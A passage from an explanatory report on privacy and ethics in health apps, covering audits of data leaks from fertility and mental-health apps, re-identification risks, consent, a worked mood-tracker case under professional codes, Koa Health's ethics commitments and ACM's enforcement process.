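An advertiser has much less reason to care about accuracy. The people flagged are about three times as likely as the average user to be depressed, which may be enough to make advertising antidepressants to them profitable. Market forces alone are therefore unlikely to stop companies from buying and selling poor inferences.

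### How an event name reveals a condition

An app can disclose an illness without sending anyone a medical record. When a user taps a button or opens a page, an SDK may send the SDK's maker a short message, called an event, with the event's name, the time and a code for the phone or the user. A name such as "miscarriage_support_opened" can reveal sensitive health information by itself.

The code is often an advertising identifier, which the phone's operating system provides and every app on the phone can share. Suppose an advertising company has an SDK in both a therapy app and a shopping app. Both SDKs send the same identifier, so the company can add "uses a therapy app" to what it knows about the shopper without reading her sessions. According to Georgiou and colleagues, Google's analytics SDK collects this identifier by default, along with the screens people view.

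In *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such disclosures in 20 Android apps for tracking periods, fertility and pregnancy. In October 2025 an experimenter performed scripted actions in the apps, such as recording a period or the loss of a pregnancy. The researchers decrypted the traffic, picked out 7,829 requests to advertising services and read the labels and values inside them. They then checked suspicious values against the apps' code.

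Two popular apps, BabyCenter and What to Expect, sent advertising networks codes for the stage of a pregnancy or the age of a baby. For example, "preg02,tri1" indicated a pregnancy in the first trimester. Page addresses could be equally revealing. While the experimenter recorded a pregnancy loss, requests from BabyCenter contained the address of a page about grief and loss.

What to Expect disclosed a pregnancy loss indirectly, through two fields. The first normally held the user's current mode, such as trying to conceive, and was empty only during the session about pregnancy loss. The second was empty in every other session but in that one contained the number 17, apparently the week in which the pregnancy had ended. Jo and colleagues concluded from the code that this was probably an accident. The developers may have blanked the first field to keep the loss private, but because it was blank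 only after a loss, the blank revealed the loss. A checklist question such as "Do we send sensitive labels to advertisers?" would probably not have helped them find the problem, because they could have truthfully answered no.

### What audits of health apps have found

Jo and colleagues found that five of the 20 apps, including those two, sent advertising networks enough data to infer how a person was using the app. They found no such disclosure in the other 15, some of which still earned money from advertisements. Advertising therefore doesn't require telling a network about a user's pregnancy. But the researchers searched for readable words, so they could have missed encoded data. They also had to exclude Flo and Clue, two of the most popular trackers, because the login didn't work in their test environment.

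An audit limited to advertising can miss other recipients of data. Researchers for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on privacy, tested six period trackers and published the results in July 2026. The foundation's *Privacy Review* of one of them, Stardust, reports that the app immediately sent each symptom the tester logged to RudderStack, a company that routes data for other companies, along with the time and a persistent user ID. Facebook received an advertising identifier and basic usage data.

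Jo and colleagues also tested Stardust and found no health data going to advertisers. The two results are compatible because RudderStack isn't an advertising network. Stardust's maker said it uses RudderStack only to carry data to its own analytics system and gives RudderStack nothing that can identify a user. That may be true, but a code that stays the same still links years of one person's symptoms, and nobody outside the company can check where RudderStack sends the data.

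Euki, another app in the same test, got a perfect score. According to CyberInsider's *Mozilla study ranks Euki as the most private period tracker*, the app stores health information on the phone and needs no account.

Georgiou and colleagues recorded which outside companies mental health apps contacted. Of the 20 apps they could use fully, 14 contacted at least one service that sells advertising or records which advertisement led someone to install an app (attribution). They could decrypt the traffic of only eight apps, so in most cases they know who received data but not what the data were, which matters because a crash report is usually far less sensitive than a diary entry.

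They also mention a much larger forthcoming study by Girish and colleagues. The next table compares it with the others. The table's last row comes from earlier research by Alfawzan and colleagues, which *Exploration of Reproductive Health Apps' Data Privacy Policies* describes.

| Audit | Apps | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 20 fertility and pregnancy trackers | 25% let advertising networks infer how someone was using the app |
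| Georgiou and colleagues | 20 mental health apps | 70% contacted an advertising or attribution service |
| Girish and colleagues | 1,548 health and fitness apps | 57% sent third parties health data with a lasting identifier |
| Alfawzan and colleagues | 23 menstrual health apps | 87% shared data with third parties |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged or used to show a trend. *A Qualitative Analysis Framework for mHealth Privacy Practices* found that 80% of the apps it covered sent personal data of some kind, but 20% sent fitness data and only 9% sent health data, so the figure depends heavily on which data is counted. The 9% would presumably have been higher if the researchers had counted the name of a therapy app as health data.

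Much less is known about what happens to the data afterwards. Georgiou and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation in which 11 data brokers (companies that trade in personal records) were willing to sell information about Americans' mental health, for as little as six cents a record. No audit cited here traces a record from a particular app to a broker, but the trade shows that buyers exist, which gives app companies a reason to pass data on.

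### Conversations with chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot can contain everything that a mood diary does, along with names, quarrels and anything else the user mentions. The log is also behavioural data because it shows when the user writes. A company could infer from the times alone that someone who writes at three every morning probably isn't sleeping well.

To follow these conversations, Georgiou and colleagues typed an unusual phrase into 12 apps. In the five where they could read the traffic, the phrase went to the app's own servers, as it must if the chatbot runs there, and they couldn't track it any further.

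One app, Rocky, exposed more. It sent the text of each coaching message to an Amazon service that turned it into speech, then stored the audio under a file name that contained the spoken sentence. The privacy policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. The messages were the coach's words, but one such as "It's understandable that you started drinking again" would still reveal what the user had told the coach.

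Most companies don't run their own large language models, so a conversation may also go to an AI provider. Of the 25 privacy policies, 14 mentioned that other companies' AI would process users' data, but only five named the providers. Three other policies, for apps whose main feature was a chatbot, did not mention outside AI. The companies behind those apps may run their own models, but users can't tell whether they do.

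Policies also differ on AI training, a secondary use of data that users may not expect. According to their policies, Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper use what people write to train AI models, while Stoic and Wysa do not. The policies of seven other apps that use AI don't mention training. Training is especially hard to undo because, even after deleting a conversation from its database, a company cannot reliably remove it from a model without expensive retraining.

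People may confide in a chatbot partly because they overestimate their legal protection. In a study summarised by Georgiou and colleagues, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Many wrongly believed that the law protected their conversations as it protects medical records. The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to make when a chatbot's replies sound as warm as a therapist's.

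### Whether privacy policies match behaviour

Informed consent depends on accurate information, which for most apps comes from the privacy policy. Georgiou and colleagues compared the privacy policies of 25 apps with the apps' code. They found 127 instances of tracking SDKs, of which the policies named 19 (15%). Only Limbic's policy named every tracker in its app. The most extreme case was Talkie, a companion chatbot with over ten million downloads, which contained 21 trackers, none of them named in its policy. The policies disclosed a larger share of camera and microphone permissions, 20 of the 33 that the apps declared.

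Naming every SDK is a strict test. Users learn something from a policy that mentions "analytics providers", even if they can't look up who those providers are. The four apps whose opening screens promised that some of the user's information was private or confidential, including Wysa and Youper, are harder to defend, because all four contained trackers that their policies didn't name.

A larger study, *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), compared the policies and traffic of 2,187 Spanish apps of all kinds. It applied a more lenient test by checking only whether the policy mentioned each type of data the app sent. Of the 1,248 apps that transmitted personal data, 39% sent at least one type that the policy left out. About 80% of transmissions from public bodies' apps included undisclosed data, compared with 20% from commercial apps. Deliberate concealment for profit is therefore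 unlikely to explain much of the gap between policies and traffic. The study suggests that SDKs export technical data automatically and that developers may not know.

Not knowing what an SDK collects is only a partial excuse for developers, who can find most of this information in the documentation before release. The makers of the most common SDKs publish what they collect. Their terms generally require developers to inform users, and several restrict or forbid sending health information.

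Better wording wouldn't fix everything either, because a company could ignore even a perfect policy. *Quality and Privacy Policy Compliance of Mental Health Care Apps in China* scored the privacy policies of 115 apps against a list of requirements. On average, the policies met 61% of the requirements, and they did worst on data destruction, at 50%. The study examined only the text of the policies, not whether companies followed them.

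Georgiou and colleagues sent their findings to all 25 developers in mid-November 2026. Within days, three had replied. Noah's developers said that the app didn't use the camera permission it declared and that they had asked for corrections. Limbic promised to remove its microphone permission. Hapday rewrote its policy to name its analytics companies and AI providers. Hapday's data still go to the same places, as far as anyone has reported, but users can now find out where. One message from outsiders who had examined the software led to a more concrete change than most published trials of ethics procedures describe.

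### Why removing names is not enough

Companies often reassure users that they remove names before reusing data. Fitbit's consent text, which *SensorLM* (2025) quotes, lets the company use data on steps, heart rate and sleep to develop new products. *LSM-2* (2025) contains nearly identical text, with a promise to leave out names, emails and anything else "that directly identifies you". Both papers describe AI models trained on such data.

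Bodies and habits can identify people even when the data doesn't include their names. Suppose a company publishes a week of nameless wristband data, and someone else has a short recording of the same person from a running club, labelled with her name. If her pulse and way of walking are distinctive enough, a program can match the two and attach her name to the whole week. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reviewed studies that tried to identify people from wearable data without names. All the studies reported high accuracy, and small fragments of data could be enough. Matching one person among millions would be harder than among a few dozen volunteers, but an attacker who knows the person's age or town can narrow the search.

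Location data is difficult to anonymise, even when researchers take precautions. Before releasing their data, the EmoPhone researchers shifted each participant's longitude by a constant amount, so a map no longer shows her real address. They kept the distances between the places she visits the same, because otherwise the data would be useless for studying how people move. Someone who knows that she works four kilometres from home, swims on Tuesdays and visits her mother on Sundays might therefore still recognise the pattern.

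They also replaced phone numbers with scrambled codes and say that nobody can recover the original digits. That is true only if they mixed in a secret value before scrambling. Otherwise, a computer can scramble every possible phone number and look for matches, because there are few enough to try them all.

Stronger privacy protection usually makes data less useful. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that the organisers of TemPredict, a large study with wearable rings, did not share any of their raw data because of confidentiality agreements. That protects participants but prevents other scientists from checking the results. Only six of the 42 digital phenotyping studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed addressed anonymisation.

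### Evidence that the data help people

Health data may also do a lot of good. *Software Reference Architecture for Real-Time Mobile Digital Phenotyping* cites studies that used activity and insulin records to forecast dangerously low blood sugar in people with diabetes, and others that used screen activity to detect early signs of a mental health crisis. Fitbit's consent text mentions published findings that its devices could help detect flu outbreaks. Therapy apps also promise support at night and at a price that people without insurance can afford.

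The evidence of benefit is mostly weaker than the evidence about transmission. An auditor who sees an app send data about a symptom from a phone has directly observed the disclosure. To show a benefit, researchers have to compare people who use an app with similar people who don't. An accurate forecast isn't enough, because a warning about low blood sugar, for example, helps only if it arrives in time and the user believes it and eats something. Of the nine long studies of depression that Amin and colleagues found, only one was randomised.

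The case for cycle trackers is weaker still. An article in the medical journal BMJ, quoted in *Privacy, and menstrual tracking apps* (Roth, 2026), argues that neither digital tracking nor planning exercise and food around the cycle has "been convincingly shown to improve health". Sarah Richardson, a historian of science who co-wrote the article, adds that records of a pregnancy that ended could become evidence in places that restrict abortion. The article is an analysis rather than a trial, and a lack of convincing evidence doesn't prove that the apps are useless. Many women simply want to know when their next period is due, and that use doesn't need a trial to justify it.

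But a calendar doesn't need an advertising network, as Euki's design shows. Some benefits, including most of the research on depression, do require pooling many people's data, but those people can be volunteers who know what they are joining. Participants in the study by Douglas and colleagues agreed to share their phone and watch data, and 73% stayed for the full year. Three later asked the researchers to delete their data, and the published results leave them out.

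## Applying the principles to a mood-tracking app

Suppose a small company makes a free mood-tracking app with 50,000 users. Every evening, users rate their mood from 1 to 10 and write a journal entry, and the app shows them how their mood has changed over the past few weeks. The company is considering four changes: recording users' location all day, including an advertising SDK, training a language model on the journals, and scanning the journals for suicidal language and alerting someone if it finds any.

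Clauses in all three of the main professional codes apply to these changes:

| Proposed change | ACM code (2018) | Software engineering code (1999) | ASA guidelines (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record location | 1.6: collect the minimum; get informed consent for automatic collection | 1.03: don't diminish privacy; 3.02: set proper and achievable goals | Principle D: collect and use no more data than necessary |
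| Include an advertising SDK | 1.6: get consent for a new purpose | 3.13: use data only as authorised; 1.07: consider economic disadvantage | Principle D: stay within consent when sharing data |
| Train a model on the journals | 1.6: get consent for a new purpose; let people delete their data | 3.12: respect the privacy of everyone affected | Principle D: stay within consent when repurposing data; disclose use for training |
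| Scan the journals and alert someone | 1.2: avoid harm; 1.7: honour confidentiality | 1.04: disclose dangers from software; 2.05: keep confidences if the public interest allows | Principle D: use confidential information only when permitted |

### Recording location all day

A product manager thinks location could help the app warn users that a low mood is coming, since people who are becoming depressed may go out less. Under principle 1.6, ACM expects the company to collect only the personal information the system needs, and to get informed consent for "automatic data collection", which would include location recorded in the background. The company therefore can't collect location secretly, or just in case somebody finds a use for it later.

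A mood diary doesn't need location data, but an app that predicts low moods might, and the company decides which to build. An engineer who distrusts a change from recording moods to predicting them can cite clause 3.02 of the IEEE Computer Society's code, under which a project's goals should be proper and achievable. Predictions of mood from phone data have often failed with new groups of users, so the goal may not be achievable.

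The team could find out whether location improves the warnings by testing them on a few hundred volunteers, with and without it. It could also test a less revealing measure, such as hours spent at home, which the phone could calculate before deleting the coordinates. If location doesn't improve the warnings, the rule on minimum collection means the app shouldn't collect it. If location improves them slightly, the team has to use its own judgment, because further testing can't determine how much accuracy would justify keeping a record of everywhere a person goes.

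Journal entries make the location record more dangerous. An entry about an argument with a sister could reveal whose house the user visited that afternoon. ACM asks for special care in merging data because of risks like this.

If the company goes ahead, it should at least explain why. *A Call for Responsible Innovation in Mobile Mental Health* (Bowie-DaBreo, Sas and colleagues, 2020) examined the British app store listings of 353 depression apps in late 2018. Only three descriptions gave reasons for the permissions the app requested.

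### Including an advertising SDK

An advertising network offers to pay the company if it includes an SDK that reports which screens each user opens.

Purpose limitation mostly determines how the company can use mood records. Users recorded their moods to understand themselves, so under principle 1.6 the company can't use the records for advertising unless users agree. The American Statistical Association applies the same rule to sharing data. The team doesn't have to estimate the harm or decide how much privacy is worth, which it had to do for location data.

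But the company could try to avoid the rule by announcing from the start that the app exists "to help you understand your mood and to show you relevant offers", which would make advertising one of the original purposes. The rule on minimum collection would still apply, and an app can show advertisements without telling the advertising network anything about the user's mood. The main dispute would then be whether users had really agreed to that purpose.

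There is also a reasonable argument for advertising, because a subscription would exclude some people who need the app. Under clause 1.07 of the 1999 code, engineers should consider how economic disadvantage can reduce access to software. Of the apps that Bowie-DaBreo and colleagues examined, 94% were free to download, and 60% were free but had advertising, purchases or subscriptions inside the app. Keeping the app accessible is a good reason to look for other funding, and perhaps to show advertisements that use no personal data, but it is a poor reason to tell an advertising network which screens users open.

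Under clause 3.01, the trade-off should be "available for consideration by the user and the public", so the company should tell people how it makes money. Bowie-DaBreo and colleagues found no information on funding sources for 84% of the apps they examined.

The codes do not settle whether a mood app should carry advertisements that use no personal data. Such an app could still show an advertisement for an online casino to someone who has just recorded her worst day of the month. The company would have to decide whether keeping the app free justifies that risk.

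### Training a model on the journals

The team would also like a language model that responds to each journal entry with a helpful question. The company already has two million entries to train the model on, but users wrote them for themselves. Purpose limitation therefore applies again, and the company has to ask users for permission before training on their entries.

A mood-tracking app should ask users for consent again when it changes its privacy policy. In *Flowing data*, an interview study of people who use menstrual cycle apps, one participant said that her app had not asked her to renew her consent in five years, although its policy had changed.

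Purpose limitation is a weaker objection here than it is to advertising, because the company can plausibly argue that improving the diary is part of the original purpose. The user may benefit from a better diary, but she gains nothing from an advertising network knowing her moods. One item in the American Statistical Association's guidelines encourages practitioners to consider how best to use the data they have, including for training, so that people's contributions do as much good as possible. They should disclose how they use it. This item doesn't replace consent, because another explicitly applies consent to repurposed data.

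Selling the model to another company would clearly be a new purpose, while counting how many users write each day clearly would not. Training on the text of the entries is less clear, and the company should ask users for permission because asking takes little effort and the entries are very private.

Even if every user agreed, the people mentioned in their journals would not have, and clause 3.12 protects their privacy too. Users also couldn't fully delete their entries after a model was trained on them. The team would need to find out whether the model repeats passages from the journals, and whether entries from 2,000 volunteers would train it almost as well as everyone's. If the volunteers' entries would, there is little reason to use other users' entries.

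*Operationalising AI ethics through the agile software development lifecycle* (Amugongo, Kriebitz and colleagues, 2023) recommends federated learning for health apps. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model back to the company, which combines them with those from other phones. The journals stay on the phones, although attackers can sometimes use the changes to work out what the training data contained. Federated learning makes training safer, but the company still needs consent because it is using the journals for a new purpose.

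### Whether tapping "agree" is informed consent

The decisions about advertising and training both depend on what counts as consent. New users usually tap "agree" beside a link to a privacy policy before they have seen the app. That tap is informed consent only if they understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse, according to Communications of the ACM.

Many users don't read an app's policies, so they can't understand them. Most participants in *Flowing data* said they had not read their app's terms or privacy policy thoroughly, and one preferred "just skipping the entire thing". People interviewed for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* didn't read terms and conditions either, and thought companies had not designed them to inform anyone.

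Reading the app's privacy policy might not help users much. *Privacy policies for FDA-authorized or FDA-recognized digital therapeutics* (Kim and Moon, 2026) analysed 36 privacy policies for software that treats a medical condition and has some form of recognition from the US Food and Drug Administration. It used four formulas to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need. On average, the policies required a grade 16.4 reading level, roughly the end of an American university degree, and all of them were above the grade 8 level that some health communication guidelines recommend. Few summarised their main points or linked to each section.

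Such formulas measure features like word and sentence length, so they don't show what readers understood. The study also left out ordinary wellness apps like the mood tracker, but there is no obvious reason to expect their policies to be easier to read. *Mapping the Apps* cites an earlier analysis in which most app privacy policies required college-level reading. It also found that FAQ pages were the easiest to follow but often left out privacy.

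People can understand phone tracking when someone explains it and checks their understanding. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, 37 older adults took a ten-question quiz before four weeks of monitoring. They scored 97% on average, and 28 got everything right the first time. The most common mistake, made by five people, was thinking the app would improve their cognitive functioning. Users of a mood tracker could easily make a similar mistake and accept monitoring because they think it is a treatment.

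The participants were a small group of volunteers who had met the researchers. People with more education scored higher on the quiz, and white participants scored higher than Black participants. A company that tested its explanation on only a few well-educated users could therefore overestimate how clear it was.

*Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* reviewed 15 studies that compared ways of presenting consent information. In 11 of them, people understood more when they received it electronically, for example in a video or an app, so the small screen doesn't seem to be the obstacle to understanding.

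The condition that users can refuse is easier to check. If one button covers the diary, location, advertising and training, a user who wants only the diary cannot refuse the rest. In *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps*, de Groot, Gadiraju and colleagues (2026) suggest "granular" consent, in which people decide separately which data to share. They add that an app could explain how each refusal would affect the quality of its personalisation.

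For most users, then, one tap on "agree" does not meet ACM's standard. The mood tracker could come much closer by asking about location in two or three plain sentences, only when a user turns on the warnings, and by asking again whenever the purpose changes. When it requests permission to use entries for training, it could add one question to check that the user knows who will use them.

Better consent screens have limits too. All the participants in *Flowing data* said they would read a simple policy, but this is easier to say in an interview than to do when using an app at bedtime. De Groot and colleagues also describe "privacy fatigue", in which people tire of privacy decisions and share data despite their worries. People may also underestimate the risks of something they like. For these reasons, de Groot and colleagues place the main responsibility on developers, who should reduce the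 risks before asking anyone to accept them. That seems right, because a user's consent to advertising doesn't give the company a reason to send the ad network more data than it needs.

### Scanning the journals and alerting someone

The codes contain principles about harm and confidentiality, but no clause clearly covers a user who writes that she is thinking of ending her life.

The duties to report danger in ACM's principle 1.2 and clause 1.04 of the 1999 code concern harm that the software could cause. A mood diary has usually not caused the despair that a user records in it, so neither clearly creates a duty to alert anyone.

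ACM's principle 1.7 allows exceptions to confidentiality only for evidence of wrongdoing, not for danger to life. Read literally, it would require the company to keep the user's entry secret even if her life were in danger. ACM probably didn't intend that, since its examples are mostly things like trade secrets and patent applications, and it wants members to read the principles together, with the public good first. An engineer could cite the public interest exception in clause 2.05 of the 1999 code to defend an alert, but the clause doesn't specify when an alert is justified.

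Under purpose limitation, the company should not send alerts without users' consent, because they didn't write their journals so that it could monitor them. This is as clear as it was for advertising but much less convincing, because a company that breaks the rule to sell advertising puts its own interests above the user's, whereas breaking it to call for help might save her life. Purpose limitation settles the question of the SDK largely because no comparably important principle opposes it. For the alert, preventing harm conflicts with both autonomy and confidentiality, and the codes don't rank these principles.

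Therapists face a similar conflict. In many countries they may break confidentiality when someone's life is in serious danger, and they commonly explain this before treatment begins. The company has no therapeutic relationship with its users, and may not know a user's real name or location.

It helps to separate detecting a crisis from deciding who finds out about it:

| Response | Who learns about the entry | What could go wrong |
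|---|---|---|
| Always show a link to a helpline, without scanning | Nobody | She may not think of using it |
| Scan the entry on the phone and offer her a helpline | Nobody | She may feel watched and stop writing honestly |
| Alert a person she chose in advance | That person | She may have chosen someone who is now part of the problem |
| Have staff read the entry and call emergency services | Strangers | Police may arrive at the home of someone who was in no danger |

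The codes support the first response. They also support the second if users know about the scan and the phone sends nothing to the company. The third mostly respects autonomy because the user has agreed to it, but the company still has to decide whether she can cancel the alert during a crisis. Her wishes at that moment matter, but she may have set up the alert because she expected to refuse help.

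The fourth response depends heavily on how often the scanner is wrong. Suppose that in a given week 50 of the 50,000 users write an entry while in serious danger, and the scanner flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people in danger and 999 who were not. Showing 999 people a helpline number they don't need does little harm, but making 999 unnecessary emergency calls would do a lot. The company would also need to know whether such calls help the 45 people in danger, and whether users would start hiding their worst thoughts once they knew staff might read them.

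de Groot and colleagues consider a related duty in an app that asks adolescents about their emotions. If someone repeatedly reports negative emotions, this might indicate a mental disorder, and they think it would be "morally right to act upon this information". They list this responsibility among the risks of collecting emotion data. One way to avoid it is therefore not to collect the data, and for extreme tiredness, which could also be a sign of illness, they suggest offering the person helpful resources.

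That reasoning is harder to apply to journals that a company already stores. If the company refuses to scan them only to avoid blame for missing something, it is protecting itself rather than its users. But if it encrypts the entries so that it cannot read them, it gives users a valuable place to write without an audience. The worst case may be a user who wrongly believes that someone is watching over her, since she might write in the app instead of calling a friend. ACM's principle 1.3, on honesty, requires disclosure of a system's limitations, so the company must at least make clear whether anyone will see what users write.

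Some users may be children. Of the depression apps on Google Play that Bowie-DaBreo and colleagues could check, 93% were rated suitable for all ages. A parent may be the obvious person to alert about a 12-year-old's entry, unless the entry is about that parent.

The duty to act becomes stronger if the app replies to users. Amugongo and colleagues mention reports of a Belgian man who killed himself after a conversation with an AI chatbot. If a model's answers could make a user worse, the danger is associated with the software, and clause 1.04 applies directly. Amugongo and colleagues would keep general language models away from people with some disorders, including generalised anxiety disorder. That would exclude many people who want a mood tracker, and the company would have to ask every user about their diagnoses. Bowie-DaBreo and colleagues suggest designing apps that assess whether a user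 can make an informed choice, so that developers don't have to choose between excluding vulnerable people and admitting them without safeguards. This aim is better, but the assessment would produce sensitive inferred data.

### A case-based framework for AI health apps

The general codes left several of these questions open, and some researchers think each kind of product needs its own set of principles. Amugongo and colleagues object to "one-size-fits-all" principles because health problems differ so much. For example, software that looks for cancer in scans raises different ethical issues from software for mental health. They propose "case-based" frameworks and offer one for mobile health apps that use AI.

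They developed it from existing guidelines, human rights and relational ethics, which focuses on people's ties to one another rather than on separate individuals. They also reviewed research on apps for diet, patient monitoring, mental health and health administration. This led them to seven principles:

- **Fairness** includes giving extra attention to the people whom a system is most likely to fail. An app that recognises food in photographs, for instance, should have voice controls for blind users.
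- **Agility** means taking account of changes in a person's condition over time.
- **Precision** is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct.
- **Safeguarding humanity** combines doing good with avoiding harm, to communities as well as individuals.
- **Respect for others** covers privacy and human oversight.
- **Trust and accountability** include deciding in advance who is responsible when the system fails.
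- **Robustness and reproducibility** mean that the system works reliably and gives the same result for the same input.

Amugongo and colleagues then assign tasks to four phases of development. While gathering requirements, a team holds workshops to learn how different communities think about privacy. During design, it decides where to process data and how to explain the results. In testing, it checks the app with real users and looks for differences by age, race and gender. After release, the team monitors the app. If something fails, the team finds the cause, corrects it and tells the people affected.

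Agility and precision are useful additions because a model trained on a user's moods in January may be wrong about her in June, and an app with low precision will mostly warn people who are well. But principles can conflict even when they are written for one kind of app. An agile model needs frequent new data, while the mood tracker is supposed to collect as little as possible. Amugongo and colleagues recommend keeping personal data on the phone, which reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

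The framework is less specific than its name implies. It covers both food recognition and mental health, which differ about as much as the cancer scans and mental health apps used to argue against general principles. "Respect for others" is also at least as broad as ACM's privacy principle. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate the framework with examples rather than a trial with developers, and they acknowledge that it may work differently in practice.

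### Choosing less sensitive data

de Groot and colleagues propose a method that deals with one decision in more detail, namely which data to use for personalising a health app. Responsible Data Selection (ReDS) has six steps:

1. Decide what the app should personalise and why.
2. Find data that might help.
3. Identify the ethical and legal risks of those data.
4. Look for less risky alternatives.
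5. Test how useful each option is, including no personalisation at all.
6. Weigh the usefulness against the risks.

The principles were applied to Grow It!, an app that gives young people daily challenges based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In each challenge, users practise one of four ways of coping, such as distraction or problem-solving. The aim was to choose challenges that users would complete, while making sure they practised all four.

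People may regard their emotions as private, and some adolescents may find questions about them upsetting. The researchers therefore considered alternatives, although emotions seemed the obvious data to use and the app already included questions about them. One alternative was how tired the user was, and they cited a study in which students disclosed tiredness almost twice as often as other feelings. Another was whether the user had completed the previous day's challenge. The app already had a record of this, so using it required no questions.

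The researchers built a simulation from 5,199 records from 1,181 people aged 12 to 25. For each way of choosing challenges, they simulated 1,000 adolescents who received one challenge a day for 28 days. The next table converts their completion rates into numbers of challenges.

| How the app chose challenges | Completed, emotion simulation | Completed, tiredness simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8 of 28 | 14.8 of 28 |
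| Using only the previous day's completion | 15.6 of 28 | 15.5 of 28 |
| Using all the data, including emotion or tiredness | 16.2 of 28 | 16.4 of 28 |

De Groot and colleagues judged tiredness an appropriate substitute for emotion because it worked about as well and seemed less sensitive. They would add safeguards, such as letting users delete their data.

The numbers also support a more cautious choice. Asking about tiredness added about one completed challenge in four weeks, compared with using only the previous day's completion. Some of that gain may have come from the rest of the full model, which also counted past challenges and planned ahead. A team could reasonably decide that one more challenge a month isn't worth asking people every day how they feel. ReDS doesn't determine which team is right, and de Groot and colleagues deliberately avoid scoring ethical risks.

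The simulation may not predict real behaviour very well. In the original study, adolescents completed about 30% of their daily challenges, whereas the simulated ones completed 53% even when the app chose challenges at random. The analysis needed questionnaire answers from around the time of each challenge, so it probably relied on the most active users. Completing a challenge isn't the same as feeling better. Because the earlier study had already collected the emotion data, this trial couldn't show that ReDS stops a team from collecting data. The researchers have not yet studied how other developers use the method.

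ReDS still adds something important to the general codes, a way to find out what "the minimum" is. To decide what location data the mood tracker should collect, the team would have to compare continuous location with hours at home, a simple question such as "Did you go out today?", and no prediction at all. A manager who wants location would then have to show how much better it is than the question.

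### Koa Health's published commitments

Koa Health, a Barcelona company that makes mental health apps, has published *Ethical Principles*, which goes further than most codes by including promises about the company's own products. Its five principles are general: improving health and happiness, giving users control, being understandable, securing data and being accountable. Each has two commitments under it, and several of these are specific enough for an outsider to check. The company promises external audits at least once a year, explanations with a reading age of no more than 11, and no revenue from showing advertisements to users.

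In *Our Approach to Ethics*, Koa Health says it needs people's trust to get the personal data its services use. To develop its principles, it defined health and happiness, then reviewed human rights declarations and frameworks from other organisations. Its sources included an IEEE initiative, the European Commission's expert group and ACM's 2017 statement on algorithms. In *Trusted & trustworthy*, the company puts its total investment in the ethics strategy at over 10,000 working hours and €1 million. Few companies as small as the one behind the mood tracker could invest that much.

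The commitment on advertising is stricter than the ACM code on part of the SDK decision, since it applies even if users consent. But it covers only revenue from showing advertisements, so a company could keep the same promise and still include an SDK that reports which advertisement led someone to install its app. A promise not to send users' data to any advertising company would rule that out.

Koa Health's *Our Governance Framework for Ethics Strategy* sets out a procedure for conflicts between principles. Staff first ask whether the trade-off is real. If it is, they choose what is best for the user's health, provided it doesn't significantly reduce her pleasure, sense of purpose or control over her affairs, and doesn't worsen inequality. This is more definite than ACM's appeal to the public good, although the company accepts that it can't set a precise threshold. The procedure might favour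 using the journals for training, because the company reasons that without research it would have no impact.

The procedure would help less with a crisis alert. An emergency call could protect a user's health while taking away her control, and the procedure doesn't specify how much loss of control is "significant" when her life may be at risk. When choosing which human rights applied to its work, the company also excluded the right to life and liberty, which is surprising for a maker of mental health apps because a crisis alert could affect both.

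Unlike the two research frameworks, Koa Health's strategy has been tested by outsiders. In 2018 and 2019, the audit firm Eticas and a university examined a prototype for bias. According to Koa Health's *Our Delivery Plan for Ethics Strategy*, the company had protected privacy so strongly that it had no direct evidence of whether the app's recommendations were worse for some groups. The auditors had to use indirect evidence, and concluded from it that the app was not biased. The company therefore decided that every product team should consider early how principles might conflict.

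A later audit by Eticas covered products that were already on sale. Smith's *Can a wellbeing app be ethical?* reports that the audit praised the company's privacy and security systems but found that the text in its apps suited readers aged 13 to 14, not the target age of 11. The company had believed it was meeting the target until Eticas measured it. Eticas also gave the company tools to check its text while writing it. Smith is the company's head of ethics, so his account is not independent, but he had little reason to invent a disappointing result. Healthcare Digital's *Koa Health's ethical triumph in latest ethics audit* reports that the 2022–2023 audit found improvements in how the company dealt with bias in measurement.

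These audits work only as long as the company keeps commissioning them. Koa Health decided against an external ethics committee because it expected little extra benefit. It admits that, beyond existing data protection and human rights law, "there is nothing to compel" its managers to carry out the strategy. It hopes that published audits will deter failure by putting its reputation at risk.

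## Who enforces the principles when a health app breaks them

Most app companies, like Koa Health, are free to drop any ethical commitment that the law doesn't require, so when one breaks a principle, someone outside the company has to impose a penalty. A professional society can discipline a member, a regulator or court can act against the company, and an app store can stop distributing the product.

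### What ACM can do to a member

Individuals can complain to ACM about a member who they think has violated its code. Under the enforcement procedure that ACM used in 2022, a disputed complaint goes through five steps:

1. The complainant identifies the relevant parts of the code and describes the facts, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation.
2. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue the complaint.
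3. Staff or committee members interview people and read documents, ideally within six months. The chair then decides whether the member violated the code and recommends a penalty.
4. A member who rejects the penalty gets a hearing before ACM's governing council. Three-quarters of all council members must agree that a violation probably occurred and what the penalty should be. The chair can instead offer a hearing before three of them.
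5. The member has 30 days to appeal.

The penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, adds that offenders may become ineligible for awards and that some bans last for life. A professor who needs to publish at ACM conferences has good reason to fear these penalties, but they would hardly affect a developer at an app company who never goes to such conferences.

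ACM investigates few complaints under the code. According to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, the organization had received 5 to 10 a year since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to pursue. It received about 100 complaints a year about publications, including complaints of plagiarism. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, so it investigates about one in 20,000 to one in 50,000 of them under the code each year. Most of the world's tens of millions of developers are not members.

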